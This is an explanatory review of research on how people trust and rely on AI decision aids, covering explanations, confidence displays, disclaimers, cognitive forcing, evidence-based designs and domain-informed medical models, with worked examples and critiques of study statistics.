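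Difficult tasks can lower trust and raise reliance at the same time. *Transparent systems, opaque results* explains that when a task gets harder, the automation makes more visible errors, which may reduce trust in it. But people also find the task harder and so depend on the automation more, sometimes even when they would do better alone. Patton, writing about workload, similarly says that when a task is very difficult, operators may have to depend on automation to keep performing acceptably, whether they trust it or not.

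Relying more on a less accurate system can be sensible. The table shows how often the X-ray tool would be right when it disagrees with a doctor, assuming yes-or-no answers and independent errors.

| Situation | Doctor's accuracy | Tool's accuracy | Tool is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor reading easy images | 90% | 95% | 68% |
| Same doctor reading hard images | 50% | 75% | 75% |
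| Top specialist reading easy images | 98% | 95% | 28% |

The doctor should expect the tool to make more errors on hard images than on easy ones, but has a stronger reason to follow it on the hard ones. If trust ratings reflect the tool's accuracy, the doctor will trust the tool less on hard images while relying on it more, and neither response will be a mistake.

People can trust a system and still rely on it very little. A specialist may correctly believe that a tool is right 95 percent of the time and still be right to reject its answer in most cases where they disagree. Lee and Moray's account, in which people weigh their trust in a system against their confidence in themselves, predicts the same behaviour. People may also not use a system they trust because it takes effort to set up.

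Patton cites Hoff and Bashir's proposal that trust and reliance are less closely related when people have little freedom to decide, or can't judge how much the automation is helping them. Nurses whose hospital requires them to follow a tool's triage score will rely on it whether or not they trust it. Sheridan suggested in 1989 that depending on automation leads people to trust it, because they want to trust the things they depend on. If so, even the modest correlations that researchers observe between trust and reliance are partly due to the effect of reliance on trust.

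### What a trust score can stand in for

A trust score is a reasonable measure of how people feel about a system. Spillner and colleagues point out that developers need this information if they care whether users find the system acceptable, because the agreement rate can be high even when users don't consider the system trustworthy.

How much users say they trust a system only weakly predicts which of them will rely on it most. If trust and reliance both follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.15, the more trusting of two randomly chosen users will also be the more reliant one about 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. This rises to 58 percent with a correlation of 0.25 and 67 percent with 0.5. Srinivasan and Thomason's much higher correlations don't contradict these figures, because those correlations come from averages over groups of decisions.

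Trust scores are more useful for comparing systems that differ in quality, but they can exaggerate how much users' behaviour differs. Patton and Wickens found that increasing the reliability of automation raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. In an extreme case, Jones's students without feedback noticed that some advisers made more errors but followed them all about equally often.

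A trust score cannot replace a measure of appropriate reliance, because even a questionnaire that perfectly predicted when people would accept a system's advice would not show whether that advice was right.

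## Explanations, warnings and workflows meant to correct reliance

Designers have tried to correct reliance in two main ways. They change the cues people see, through explanations, confidence displays and disclaimers, or they change how much effort it takes to accept or check advice, through workflows such as making people answer before they see it. Many of these designs change how often people follow advice, but few have been shown to help people tell right advice from wrong.

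A simple way to separate the two effects is to subtract the percentage of wrong advice people follow from the percentage of right advice they follow. When the doctor and the X-ray tool disagreed, the doctor followed 80 percent of its right advice and 60 percent of its wrong advice, a gap of 20 points. Suppose a warning lowers these figures to 60 and 40 percent. Over-reliance has fallen by a third, but the gap is still 20 points, so the doctor follows less advice overall and is no better at telling right advice from wrong. Across 30 pieces of right advice and 10 of wrong advice, the warning would prevent 2 errors and cause 6 new ones.

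### Explanations

An explanation can make advice easier to check. If the X-ray tool outlines the area where it detected a collapsed lung, and the outline surrounds a fold of skin, the doctor can reject the answer in seconds. If the tool instead lists how much each of 200 image regions contributed to its answer, reading the list may take longer than reading the X-ray. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone.

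Explanations can also raise trust in people who never check them, because these people take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. An AI can usually explain a wrong answer as smoothly as a right one, so their trust rises in both cases.

*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 200 people that looked for both effects. Participants judged whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000, and could change their answers after seeing an AI's. About half, chosen at random, also saw how much features of the car had contributed to the AI's answer. The researchers altered some of the input data so that the AI was right only half the time, and gave participants no feedback. Participants later rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible it was for the outcome.

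On average, participants changed a right answer to a wrong one 1.0 times and a wrong answer to a right one 0.6 times, so the advice did slightly more harm than good. The researchers' structural equation model splits the link between perceived transparency and harmful changes into three paths:

| Path from perceived transparency to harmful changes | Effect |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the AI's competence | +0.211 |
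| Through holding the AI responsible | +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

Matschak and colleagues conclude that transparency helps people avoid wrong advice, but that it also makes them trust the AI more and feel less responsible, and that these effects outweigh the benefit. This is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly, because the researchers randomised only whether people saw explanations. Seeing explanations correlated at 0.105 with harmful changes and at 0.039 with helpful ones, and with 200 people both correlations could be due to chance.

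The direct protective effect of transparency is also doubtful. People who found the AI more transparent made slightly more harmful changes (a correlation of 0.139). Transparency predicts fewer harmful changes only after the model adjusts for trust and responsibility, and that adjustment may be misleading because the ratings of transparency and trust were strongly correlated (0.774).

The researchers also stress that they found no significant paths through trust or responsibility to helpful changes. But the total effect of transparency on helpful changes was 0.174, almost the same as its effect on harmful ones. People who found the AI transparent seem to have changed their answers more often, with no sign that they were better at judging when to change them.

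Source links are a kind of explanation that people can check independently, but they share a weakness with other explanations. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but citations can also increase trust when the sources barely support the answer.

### Confidence displays

A confidence display can improve discrimination if the AI's confidence is higher when it is right. Suppose the X-ray tool is right about 80 of 100 patients. It shows high confidence for 60 of them and is right about 57, and it shows low confidence for the other 40 and is right about 23. The doctor then knows which answers to check. If the tool instead showed 90 percent confidence for every patient, the display could only make the doctor follow the tool more.

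People also have to understand what a confidence percentage means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots about confidence displays. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so the user wouldn't need to.

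The researchers then showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. The answer was right or wrong, and it appeared with a confidence display, source icons, icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed, or none of these. Some of the errors were serious, such as a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug that was five times too high. On average, participants rated the accuracy of wrong answers at 3.63 out of 5 and right answers at 3.78.

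The displays had little effect on trust. It was about 0.15 standard deviations higher with simple labels and source icons than with percentages. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display made no detectable difference, but trust was almost two standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The displays may still be useful, since people need them most when they can't find out whether an answer is right. But the experiment could not show that they help, because participants rated a screenshot and made no decision.

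In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured people's decisions. They asked 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions and showed them a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open the model's links or search the web before deciding. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole answer, a diagram with a score for each step of the argument, or the answer with uncertain words shaded red.

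| Display | Followed right answers | Followed wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| One score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Shaded words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

Although shading uncertain words signals doubt, it made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, and left the gap between the two unchanged. Readers may have assumed the unshaded words were safe to trust. The gap was smaller with a single score, but this could be due to chance. None of the displays detectably changed accuracy.

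The step-by-step diagram reduced checking instead. People who saw it opened links for 32 percent of questions, compared with 56 percent without any display, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge the answer without outside help. If so, they didn't judge it any better, though checking less didn't measurably reduce their accuracy. Checking was hard in this experiment. One participant who reported carefully verifying answers online and feeling very confident got only half of them right.

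These results may be due more to the quality of the scores than to the practice of displaying them. The researchers chose not to select for good uncertainty estimates because they wanted to reflect current methods, which often produce high confidence in wrong answers. They also used a different visual format for each level of detail, so the format could explain some of the differences between groups.

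Other displays have made people more cautious without always making them better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced over-reliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

### Disclaimers

A general disclaimer, such as a notice that AI can make mistakes, is the same on every answer. A doctor therefore cannot use it to tell which answers are wrong, although it might prompt the doctor to check more of them.

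In Todkar (2026), *The Transparency Trap*, 52 people gave 378 sets of ratings to short paragraphs of advice or information about finance, medicine and AI. Each paragraph had either no disclaimer, a small or bold one at the end, or a banner at the top. Average trust was high, at 3.94 out of 5. Participants' average ratings of how much the disclaimer had influenced them ranged only from 3.12 to 3.40 across placements, and these differences could be due to chance.

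The lowest of those averages came from paragraphs that had no disclaimer. If people report a moderate influence from a warning they never saw, their reports are a poor measure of warnings' effects. A more interesting result is one respondent's comment that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it. Todkar calls this a transparency paradox. A few such comments show that a disclaimer can backfire with some readers, but not that disclaimers make people overconfident on average. The study also did not measure whether anyone acted on the advice.

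### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs are meant to stop people from accepting advice just because that is quicker than checking it. They might make people answer before seeing the advice, wait for it, or ask for it.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes the best-known test, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. It reports that showing recommendations on request or after a delay reduced over-reliance compared with showing them at once with an explanation, but did not improve performance. This could happen if people became more reluctant to accept any advice, since the errors from rejecting good advice would offset those avoided by rejecting bad advice. People also tended to dislike the designs that reduced over-reliance most.

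The questions a design makes people consider may matter more than the interruption. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

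Questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding to mental effort. Adding what-if questions did not reduce it further. In separate interviews with 12 people, however, users found the what-if questions more helpful, even though these were less effective.

Forcing designs can also fail. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, and three such designs did not reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The failure was clearest among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who presumably need these designs most. Matschak and colleagues recommend making users record their own judgement before they see an explanation, but Spillner's participants over-relied more when they had to answer first.

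### Evidence in place of a recommendation

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed a more radical change, which he called evaluative AI. He argued that decision support should help people weigh the possible conclusions, or hypotheses, instead of giving them one conclusion and justifying it, as most systems do. For example, a medical system would indicate that diseases A and C are the most likely and let the doctor examine the evidence for and against each, rather than stating that the patient has A.

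One way to measure that evidence is the weight of evidence:

weight = log [ P(sign | hypothesis) / P(sign | other hypotheses) ]

The weight is positive if the sign is more common when the hypothesis is true, and negative if it is less common. Suppose a sign appears in 60 percent of patients with disease A and 20 percent of patients without it. The ratio is 3, so the sign's weight is log 3, or about 1.1. If a second sign is half as common in patients with disease A as in others, its weight is −0.7. If the signs are independent within each group, their weights add up to 0.4, so together they multiply the odds of disease A by 1.5.

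Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this approach with 302 people, who judged whether houses had a low, medium or high price. Each person saw 12 houses, and the AI's prediction was right for six of them. One group saw the prediction and the evidence about it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. The third saw evidence for and against all three price levels, also without the prediction.

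| What people saw | Matched right predictions | Matched wrong predictions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 82.2% | 73.9% | About 8 points |
| Evidence for the hidden prediction | 58.8% | 54.2% | About 5 points |
| Evidence on all three price levels | 75.6% | 53.3% | About 22 points |

Hiding the prediction made people match it less often whether it was right or wrong. Showing evidence on every option reduced matches with wrong predictions by just as much but preserved most of the matches with right ones. This is some of the clearest evidence that a design can improve discrimination, and it took people no more time. (Two of the groups never saw the prediction, so their matches measure agreement, not reliance.)

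The evidence was still no more reliable than the model behind it. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price and much of it counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw it chose medium, but the actual price was high.

Kornowicz found no such benefit in a preregistered experiment with 375 people in Germany. Participants saw 20 characteristics of each of four people and estimated the chance that each person earned more than the median income. Some participants had no help, while others saw an AI's estimate, evidence for and against, or both. The rest tested evaluative AI, with buttons they could press to reveal the evidence.

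Kornowicz scored each estimate by the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, so lower is better and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. People who saw only the AI's estimate averaged 0.173, people without help 0.200 and people with evaluative AI 0.230. These differences could be due to chance, but nothing in them suggests that evaluative AI helped. People with evaluative AI also took about 52 seconds per decision, compared with 41 for people without help, and only 63 percent of them opened the evidence every time.

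The number of options may explain the conflict between the two experiments. When there are only two, evidence against one is evidence for the other, so a list of pros and cons adds nothing to an ordinary explanation of a recommendation. With three price levels, seeing all the evidence, rather than only the evidence about the AI's prediction, let people tell when its second choice was almost as well supported as its first.

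If this is right, the benefit in Le's experiment came from the extra information and not from withholding the recommendation. Researchers could test this by showing people the AI's recommendation along with the evidence on all three options.

### Help that depends on trust

The designs above treat every user alike, but a doctor who distrusts a tool and one who trusts it completely are likely to make opposite mistakes. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tested help that appeared only when a person's trust was very low or very high. They used the same procedure as in their preliminary study, with 30 people answering science questions or 20 doctors making diagnoses in each condition.

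When a person's last trust rating was below 5 out of 10, the AI added a few sentences supporting its answer. In these cases, under-reliance fell by 13 to 31 percent, depending on the task and the AI, and the accuracy of final decisions rose by 10 to 19 percent. Showing the explanations every time did not bring similar gains and made the doctors less accurate.

When trust was above 8, the AI instead gave one or two reasons its answer might be wrong, which the researchers call a counter-explanation. Over-reliance in these moments fell by 10 to 23 percent. Counter-explanations worked less well when people saw them every time. Using both kinds of help in the same session, each at its own level of trust, worked better than using either alone.

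In another experiment, people with high trust had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could decide, and this alone reduced over-reliance. The wait may encourage people to think because accepting the advice at once no longer saves as much time. People with low trust were shown, for ten seconds before the advice appeared, a message that the AI was thinking, which had little effect. The supporting explanations also came with a 15-second wait, so some of their benefit may have come from the time people spent with the advice in front of them.

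Finally, the researchers replaced the simulated AI with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and gave 30 people adaptive help and 30 people none.

| Moments compared | Measure | No help | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | Right advice rejected | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High trust | Wrong advice accepted | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Low and high trust together | Gap between right and wrong advice followed | 16.5 points | 31.8 points |
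| Low and high trust together | Final decisions correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The wider gap suggests that adaptive help improved discrimination, and did not merely push distrustful people to accept more advice and trusting people to accept less. (Srinivasan and Thomason report the sum of over-reliance and under-reliance, and the gap is 100 minus that sum.)

The researchers assigned people to conditions at random but compared only the moments when trust was low or high, and the help itself could change who reached those moments. For example, if explanations raise the trust of the most open-minded sceptics, the people still at low trust will differ from those at low trust in the other group. Results across all disagreements also improved in most comparisons, but by less, and the researchers did not test whether those improvements were larger than chance would produce.

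The method also requires an estimate of how much the user trusts the AI. Participants in these experiments reported their trust after every problem, which few doctors would be willing to do. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from session records, using the AI's accuracy on the last five problems, running scores that gave more weight to recent results, and a statistical model trained on 45 earlier sessions. In 30 new sessions, the estimates correlated only 0.25 to 0.51 with reported trust.

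The methods were worse at identifying when help was needed. None scored above 0.5 on a standard measure that combines how many such moments a method finds with how often its alarms are correct. A method would score 0.5 if it found half of the low-trust moments and half of its alarms were wrong. Many explanations would then reach people who were better off without them. The estimates also depended on whether the AI's earlier answers were right, which is often unknown in normal use.

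Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge that high trust does not always need correcting. Suppose a tool is right in 90 of 100 disagreements with a trusting doctor. If counter-explanations lower the doctor's acceptance of wrong advice by 14 percentage points, as they did with the language model, they prevent 1.4 errors. But if they also lower acceptance of right advice by 2 points, they cause 1.8 errors. Such help therefore has to target the tool's errors more precisely when the tool is more accurate.

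### How often interventions succeed

Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven with a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five with a negative effect and six with no explicit effect. They list cognitive forcing, second opinions and explanations that encourage deduction as positive. Explanations based on examples or features, and displays of the AI's uncertainty, had no clear effect.

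This tally can't be read as a success rate, because most of the negative entries describe circumstances rather than remedies. Examples are a difficult task, a poor first impression of the system and the user's knowledge of the subject. These entries show when people rely badly, but not that five attempts to help them backfired. The tally also gives a large, careful experiment the same weight as a small one.

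Some of the positive results may reflect people becoming more reluctant to accept advice in general. At least three of the experiments that reported over-reliance did not report under-reliance or RAIR, so they did not show whether people also rejected more correct advice. A design that made people reject all of the AI's advice would get a perfect score if judged only on over-reliance.

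## Building domain knowledge into the system

Designers can also build the knowledge of a field into an AI system. Unlike explanations, warnings and workflows, which mostly leave the AI's answers unchanged, this might make the answers more accurate. It might also give experts something to check them against.

A hospital tool might warn doctors when a patient is likely to develop acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Its designers could build kidney doctors' knowledge into its inputs, the model that turns them into a risk estimate, or the explanation that comes with each warning.

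### Inputs, model and explanation

Designers can ask kidney doctors which features of a patient's record matter, instead of feeding the model the whole record. The doctors might choose blood pressure, drugs that can harm the kidneys, and recent changes in creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (Kornowicz and Thommes, 2024) cites a study in which features from a literature review significantly improved the accuracy of a heart disease classifier.

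Knowledge can also constrain the model itself. Designers usually train a model by minimising its loss, a number that grows as its predictions get worse. Von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019), in *Informed Machine Learning*, describe how designers can add a term for broken rules:

loss = w₁ × prediction errors + w₂ × complexity + w₃ × rule violations

The weights (w₁, w₂ and w₃) determine how much each term matters. Suppose the rule is that predicted risk may not fall as the dose of a harmful drug rises. If the model predicts a 12 percent risk for a patient at a low dose and 9 percent at a high one, the violation is 3 points. If it predicts 14 percent at the high dose, there is no violation. Designers can calculate this without knowing the patient's outcome, so they can apply the rule even to cases where the outcome was never recorded or isn't yet known.

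These rules can come from physics, such as the law that water deep in a lake is at least as dense as the water above it, or from experience, such as a surgeon's observation that larger tumours spread to more lymph nodes. Designers can also build knowledge into the model's structure or add simulated cases to its training data.

A true rule can still make a model's forecasts worse. In this invented example, 200 patients receive an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys:

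| Patients | Low dose | Injured | High dose | Injured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with weak kidneys | 80 | 16 (20%) | 20 | 6 (30%) |
| 100 with healthy kidneys | 20 | 1 (5%) | 80 | 8 (10%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 17 (17%) | 100 | 14 (14%) |

The high dose is more dangerous both for patients with weak kidneys and for those with healthy ones. But doctors mostly give the low dose to patients with weak kidneys, so across all patients the risk falls from 17 to 14 percent as the dose rises. A model can obey the rule and still fit the data only if it includes kidney function. Without that information, a model that obeys the rule can do no better than predict 15.5 percent for everyone, which is a slightly worse forecast. If it breaks the rule, a doctor might wrongly conclude that a higher dose is safer.

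Finally, designers can write explanations in the field's own concepts. *User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (Rong, Castner and colleagues, 2022) describes a chest X-ray model that first estimated the probability of 13 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs, then used only those estimates to choose between pneumonia, heart failure and a normal result. Radiologists could move a slider to correct any finding they disagreed with. Because the diagnosis depended on the findings, the explanation reflected how the model worked.

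### No settled meaning

"Domain-informed AI" has no settled meaning. Von Rueden's team prefer "informed machine learning", which they define as learning from both data and prior knowledge that exists separately from the data and that designers integrate explicitly. They propose it as an umbrella term for approaches such as "physics-informed deep learning" and "physics-guided neural networks".

Their definition generally excludes features that experts choose by hand, because that choice is closely tied to the rest of the model's design. They look for knowledge in the training data, the set of possible models, the learning algorithm and a final check of the results, but not in explanations.

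Cappuccio, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues (2025) do almost the reverse in *Integrating human knowledge for explainable AI*. They leave the learning algorithms alone and add expert knowledge through the structure of the data, the features and the explanations. Many explanation methods create slightly altered copies of a case and record how the model's answer changes. The team uses expert knowledge to make these copies more realistic. In case studies of COVID-19 incidence and ship movements, they report that their models matched expert reasoning better, though a closer match doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate.

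A hospital therefore needs to ask where developers added domain knowledge to a tool and whether doing so improved its accuracy, because the term "domain-informed" alone conveys little.

### Two paths from knowledge to decisions

Domain knowledge can affect decisions in two ways:

knowledge in the model → reliability → decision quality

knowledge in the explanation → plausibility → trust → reliance → decision quality

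Ideally the two work together. Suppose the kidney tool issues 100 warnings, and 60 are right. Its explanations reflect what the model used, and they cite a recognised cause of kidney injury for 54 of the right warnings and 10 of the wrong ones. A doctor who follows only warnings with a recognised cause will follow 90 percent of the right ones and 25 percent of the wrong ones. Plausibility is a useful cue here because right warnings are more likely than wrong ones to have a plausible explanation.

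Now suppose the company has a language model write a sensible medical reason for every warning. The warnings are no more accurate than before, but all 100 now look plausible. The same doctor will follow all of them, including 40 wrong ones instead of 10. Trust has risen through the second path alone, and the doctor can no longer use plausibility to screen out wrong warnings.

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) created explanations of roughly this kind for an experiment. The instructions told a language model to read an AI's long reasoning and write three alternative reasons for the AI's decision, in the first person and as if working out the answer at that moment. As the title indicates, showing people AI reasoning raised their trust but made them contribute less of what only they knew. This loss could matter a great deal when a doctor has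 just seen a patient stop drinking, because the kidney tool may not have that information.

Some philosophers question whether medical AI needs plausible reasons. Mattioli and Pelillo (2026), in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, describe Alex John London's argument that accuracy should come first because medicine often succeeds by relying on tested associations without a robust causal model. His critics reply that trust also requires justification and accountability, and that medical explanations should rest on testable causal claims. London's argument is strongest when a doctor only needs a forecast and weaker when the doctor has to decide what to change. In the antibiotic example, an accurate association between dose and injury would suggest the wrong treatment.

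### What experts reward in an explanation

In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023) tested whether people care more about an explanation's faithfulness (whether it reflects how the model works) or its match with what they already know. They asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to recommend or reject imaginary AI models, including four that distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung. For each model, participants saw an X-ray with either a medically relevant or an irrelevant region highlighted, and a faithfulness score that was either very high or very low. The researchers told them that every model was 97 percent accurate.

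Answers ranged from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table gives the average change in each group's answers.

| Change in the explanation | Doctors | Students |
|---|---|---|
| From irrelevant to relevant region, when faithful | +1.81 | +0.23 |
| From irrelevant to relevant region, when unfaithful | +1.11 | 0.00 |
| From unfaithful to faithful, when the region is relevant | +0.82 | +0.32 |
| From unfaithful to faithful, when the region is irrelevant | +0.11 | +0.09 |

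Only the doctors' preference for relevant regions was too large to attribute to chance after the researchers corrected for running 36 tests. (The paper gives the corrected threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05/36 is about 0.0014, and the results it marks as significant fit the second figure.)

The second row is the most worrying. An unfaithful explanation gives almost no information about which features the model used, so it shouldn't matter whether the explanation highlights the right part of the lung. Yet doctors rated these models more than a point higher when it did. Plausibility raised their trust even though the stated accuracy was always the same.

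Even a little knowledge seems to have this effect. The participants also judged models that classified butterflies. Doctors who hadn't learned to tell male monarchs from females showed no clear preference for relevant regions. After the researchers taught both groups to tell monarchs from another species, both strongly preferred relevant regions.

Han's team also conclude that laypeople base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence is weak. Only one of the four relevant comparisons was significant, and it came from doctors judging butterflies. The students judging X-rays didn't respond clearly to anything.

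Some of the doctors' behaviour was sensible, such as rejecting a model with 97 percent accuracy because it relied on the wrong part of an image. Such a model may be using a shortcut that will fail in another hospital. The doctors may also have struggled to use an unfamiliar faithfulness score after a short introduction. They were recommending models rather than diagnosing patients, so the experiment did not measure reliance on advice.

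Explanations in medical terms don't guarantee agreement, either. Rong's model was 74 percent accurate in testing, but the five professionals who tried it agreed with only 46 percent of its diagnoses. Each saw only six images, so the true agreement rate could easily be anywhere from 30 to 64 percent. Their average trust was 3.2 out of 5. The researchers conclude that trust needs to improve, but the model was poor at identifying the findings that made up its explanations, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Radiologists who noticed this had good reason to doubt the model.

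People also differ in how they react when a model's predictions surprise them. In the small pilot study *Trust in Prediction Models* (2021), two participants lost trust when the predictions diverged from what they expected. Two others noticed the same divergence but responded differently, one of them apparently because he trusted the statistical method itself. Technical training does not guarantee good judgement. Jacovi and Miller cite an experiment in which even data scientists came to trust models without warrant.

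Checking against prior belief can also lead people to reject the truth. In *Contextualization or Rationalization?* (2026), a participant refused to believe a chart in which people who exercised more had higher cholesterol, because exercise couldn't cause that. But the trend could be real without exercise causing it, for example if older people exercised more.

### Causal diagrams as decision aids

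Causal diagrams seem well suited to giving people a field's knowledge because they show what people could change and what would follow. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments that tested this idea without an AI adviser. The researchers drew simple diagrams from current guidance, similar to those that algorithms can learn from data, and asked people to choose the best action for someone else.

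In the first experiment, 1,718 people advised a student on how to avoid gaining weight. Without extra information, 88.8 percent chose the best answer, a healthy diet. Accuracy fell to 80.1 percent with a diagram of the causes of weight gain and to 82.7 percent with the same information as text.

A diagram about diabetes raised accuracy from 69.9 to 86.6 percent among people who had never managed the disease themselves. Among people with type 2 diabetes, accuracy fell from 61.5 to 50 percent, but this compares 8 of 13 people with 5 of 10, so the drop could easily be chance.

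Confidence followed the same pattern in the third experiment. With a diagram, the share of people who were very confident fell from 82.6 to 69.5 percent on the weight question. On the diabetes question, it rose from 41.7 to 68.8 percent among people without diabetes. Accuracy moved in the same direction as confidence on both questions, so the drop in confidence wasn't necessarily a mistake.

Zheng and her co-authors suggest that people struggle to combine a diagram with beliefs they already hold. People did well with diagrams about invented robots and aliens, so they could read them. Diagrams on familiar topics changed people's accuracy, so they weren't ignoring those either. But "experience" in these experiments mostly meant everyday familiarity, not professional expertise, and people who rated their knowledge of diabetes highly did slightly worse on a test of it. Causal information also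 didn't consistently help inexperienced people. In the fourth experiment, it did not significantly help people without diabetes on a new question about the disease.

*Causal information changes how we reason* (2025) reports a follow-up in which 337 people answered 61.6 percent of questions correctly without causal information, 53.5 percent with text and 50.1 percent with a diagram. Participants who said the text partly matched their beliefs tended to do worse, while those who relied entirely on the diagram tended to do better. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that the difficulty lies in combining two sources of information.

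Novices may have less knowledge of their own to combine with the AI's advice. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people who couldn't solve a problem performed much better when they saw a language model's reasoning, or a summary of it, along with its answer than when they saw the answer alone. People who knew the answer could check the AI without this help.

Designers could respond by simplifying diagrams for experts, but this could reduce the experts' trust. *Absence Makes the Trust in Causal Models Grow Stronger* (Kleinberg, Alay and Marsh, 2022) found that people trusted a causal model less when it omitted a factor they expected to see. A kidney doctor, for example, might distrust a diagram that omits dehydration, even if dehydration is irrelevant to the patient. Yet the paper also notes that people choose better when they get only the information they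 need.

Designers may be able to keep the factors that experts expect if they highlight the two or three that matter for the decision. The 2025 paper cites earlier research in which highlighting the relevant paths in a complex diagram worked about as well as showing only those paths.

### Expert labels and human-like advisers

People like to hear that experts helped build a system. Kornowicz and Thommes let 109 people choose whether experts, an algorithm or both would select the features for an AI that predicted heart disease and football results. Participants chose both 48 percent of the time, experts alone 32 percent and an algorithm alone 20 percent.

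These preferences had no detectable effect on reliance. Across all 216 participants, including those whom the researchers assigned to a method, the AI's answer was adopted in about 45 percent of disagreements, and this rate didn't differ significantly between methods. The experiment could have missed a moderate effect, since its estimates are compatible with an expert label doing anything from lowering the odds of a switch by 14 percent to raising them by 87 percent.

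The researchers had chosen the features themselves, so the advice was identical under every label. The experiment therefore tested how the reputation of expert knowledge affects users, not whether that knowledge improves accuracy. A hospital can't conclude from it that involving kidney doctors would have no benefit.

Expert users might also be less swayed by irrelevant cues. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) had 1,256 people ask a financial chatbot for advice, and randomly varied whether it had a human photo, name and conversational style. People who considered the chatbot more human-like trusted its competence more, but the link was weaker among those who said they knew more about finance. Each additional point of perceived human-likeness was associated with 0.25 more points of trust when self-rated knowledge was low and 0.17 more when it was high.

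This is limited evidence that knowledge protects people from human-like design. The design had no detectable effect on trust, and participants rated human-likeness and trust together after the conversation. Participants also rated their own knowledge, and in Zheng's fourth experiment self-rated knowledge of finance had no clear relationship with test scores. People who claimed more knowledge even trusted the chatbot slightly more overall.

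### Six design principles

The table lists six principles for domain-informed decision support. Some have named proponents, and others are inferences from the experiments. No study has tested all six together.

| Principle | Link in the causal chain | Origin | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode only knowledge that improves tested accuracy | Model to reliability | Inference from research on informed machine learning | Good evidence that knowledge can help, but benefits vary by case |
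| Show where the model departs from accepted theory | Reliability to cues | von Rueden and colleagues, for marking suspicious predictions | Technically feasible, with little evidence about users |
| Explain in terms that users can check | Cues to trust | *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* | Mixed, because experts also reward plausible but unfaithful explanations |
| Mark the limits of validity | Cues to trust | Inference from Jacovi and Miller's argument about patterns of error | Mostly indirect |
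| Return outcomes to users | Outcomes to later trust and reliance | Inference from Jones and colleagues' experiments | Strong for students, untested here for doctors |
| Evaluate discrimination with real experts | Reliance to decision quality | Partly Mattioli and Pelillo, who want researchers to test trust explicitly | Moderate, since experts and laypeople respond to different cues |

To decide whether to encode the rule about dose, the kidney tool's designers could train the model with and without it, then compare both versions on patients from a later year and another hospital. If the rule makes forecasts worse, the model may be missing kidney function or some other important input. If doctors will also use the tool to choose a dose, accurate forecasts aren't enough. The designers would also need evidence about what happens when doctors change the dose, ideally from a randomised trial.

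When the tool predicts an injury without finding a recognised cause, it could note this beside the warning. In the earlier example, 54 of the 64 warnings with a recognised cause were right (84 percent), compared with 6 of the 36 without one (17 percent). Von Rueden's team mention discarding predictions that break known constraints instead of marking them, but discarding these 36 warnings would hide six real injuries. Marking them lets a doctor order another blood test before changing treatment, though doctors may dismiss every marked warning, as the participant dismissed the cholesterol chart.

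The explanation could state that creatinine has risen by half since Tuesday, that the patient started ibuprofen on Monday and that blood pressure was low overnight. A doctor can check each of these facts in the record. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) recommends this kind of causal reasoning in the language of the field, and allows it to omit detail but not to be wrong. AI experts consulted for the paper worried that users would lose track of where the information came from, so each fact should link to its source in the record. Designers also need to confirm that these facts influenced the model's answer, or the tool would reproduce the problem in Han's experiment.

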